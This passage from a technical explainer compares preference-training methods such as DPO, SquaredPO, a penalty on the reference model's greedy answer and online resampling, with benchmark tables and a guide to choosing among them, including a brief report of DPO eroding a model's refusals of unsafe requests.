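SquaredPO held steady while DPO got much worse, but SquaredPO never clearly beat the 50% that a model that had learned nothing would score. DPO did at least as well after one epoch, so stopping it early would have worked as well here. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the three methods were nearly tied after one epoch. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, and trained only small adapter weights (LoRA) rather than the whole model, so a tuned run might do better.

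### Penalising the reference model's own answer

All the losses above use only the two responses in the pair. Sun's method, the other method called DPOP, adds a third response. Before training, the reference model generates an answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. Training then minimises the usual DPO loss and also lowers the probability of this greedy answer, y_g.

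A gate decides when the penalty applies. Let

r = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)

The penalty is zero unless r is negative, which means that the model still finds the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. In the best version its weight is −r, so it is strongest where the model's ranking is most wrong. Training treats r as a constant here and cannot lower the loss by changing the gate itself. The penalty is

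−(2/β_p) log σ(−β_p × [average log-probability per token of y_g] − γ_p)

where β_p and γ_p are settings that control its shape.

As printed, the gate uses log-probabilities summed over the whole response, so a difference in length alone can activate the penalty. If every token has probability 0.5, a 400-token preferred response and a 300-token rejected one give r = −69. The penalty would then have a weight of 69, even though both responses have the same probability per token.

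Sun trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. AlphaDPO, one of the baselines, adjusts its target margin for each pair.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate | Llama-3-8B, length | Gemma-2-9B, length-controlled win rate | Gemma-2-9B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.84% | 1,909 | 66.90% | 1,900 |
| SimPO | 44.01% | 1,763 | 73.08% | 1,754 |
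| AlphaDPO | 41.48% | 1,675 | 74.90% | 1,682 |
| Greedy-answer penalty | 46.35% | 2,057 | 78.22% | 1,970 |

The method beat the best baseline by 2.3 points on Llama and 3.3 on Gemma, but its answers were longer than those of any baseline. The true advantage is probably smaller, because Sun ranked the penalty's settings by their scores on the same benchmark. The fifth-best setting on Llama scored 43.52%, below SimPO. The form of the penalty also matters, because one that directly penalised each token of the greedy answer scored 41.36%, slightly worse than plain DPO.

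This approach acts directly on the unseen response most likely to gain probability from the squeezing effect. But it assumes that the reference model's greedy answer is bad whenever the gate is open. That assumption would be dangerous in the refusal experiment, where the greedy answer to an unsafe request was usually a refusal. Sun tested no safety or reasoning tasks and does not resolve how to tell harmful greedy answers from acceptable ones.

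### Sampling new responses during training

Sampling from the model during training can show whether the probability outside a preference pair is on good answers or harmful ones, which a loss computed on that fixed pair can't show. Responses that have gained probability appear in the samples, and a judge can label them.

In the refusal experiment, Llama complied with two thirds of the unsafe requests after DPO. If the researchers had then sampled two new responses per prompt, and every prompt had the same refusal rate, about 44% of the new pairs would have contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Fewer than 9% of the original pairs did. In practice the share would be lower than 44%, since some prompts are much more likely than others to draw a refusal. Still, training on the new pairs could have reduced the probability of the answers that had become more likely.

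New samples can correct a shift in probability only if the model generates them after the shift. The pairs in that experiment were on-policy in the sense that each model had written its own, but the models wrote them all before training began, and displacement still occurred.

Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which online training, with new feedback on new responses, reduced overoptimisation. Their own guarantee for fixed data applies only to comparisons with models that the data cover. Finding and confirming better answers outside that coverage requires new labels.

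The earlier results from Dai and colleagues and from Pang and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, but neither isolates the effect of new responses. Dai and colleagues also used a separate reward model and a different penalty, and Pang and colleagues trained for longer with each round.

Sampling is slow, it can miss rare failures, and the model learns the judge's mistakes. Also, as a model gets better at refusing, more of its new pairs will contain two refusals, which is the situation that caused the collapse. Razin and colleagues note that repeated rounds of preference training lead to this situation, so a developer who resamples still needs to filter the pairs.

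### Which option to choose

| Situation | Better choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most pairs hold two responses of the same kind, such as two refusals | Filter by label or by length-normalised CHES | Too few pairs remain |
| The pairs are distinct, and the preferred responses are better than the model's own | Keep DPO and add a small supervised term | Good unseen answers lose probability |
| The loss keeps falling because rejected responses are collapsing | BDPO, or DPO-Shift with κ slightly below 1 | The model learns less from rejected responses |
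| Training overrates responses that were rare under the reference model | χPO | Little protection once both responses have fallen |
| Quality drops after the first epoch | Stop earlier, or try SquaredPO if more epochs are necessary | The model barely improves |
| The reference model's usual answers are known to be poor | Sun's greedy-answer penalty | It suppresses good answers if that judgement is wrong |
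| Bad unseen answers are already appearing, and a reliable judge is available | Sample and label new responses during training | Cost, and errors by the judge |

Filtering is a sensible first test because it requires no new loss and, with CHES, only one pass through the model. A developer can train one model on the filtered pairs and another on a random subset of the same size, then compare their samples. If both models do equally well, similarity within the pairs was probably not the cause, and the next step would be to change the loss or use new responses.
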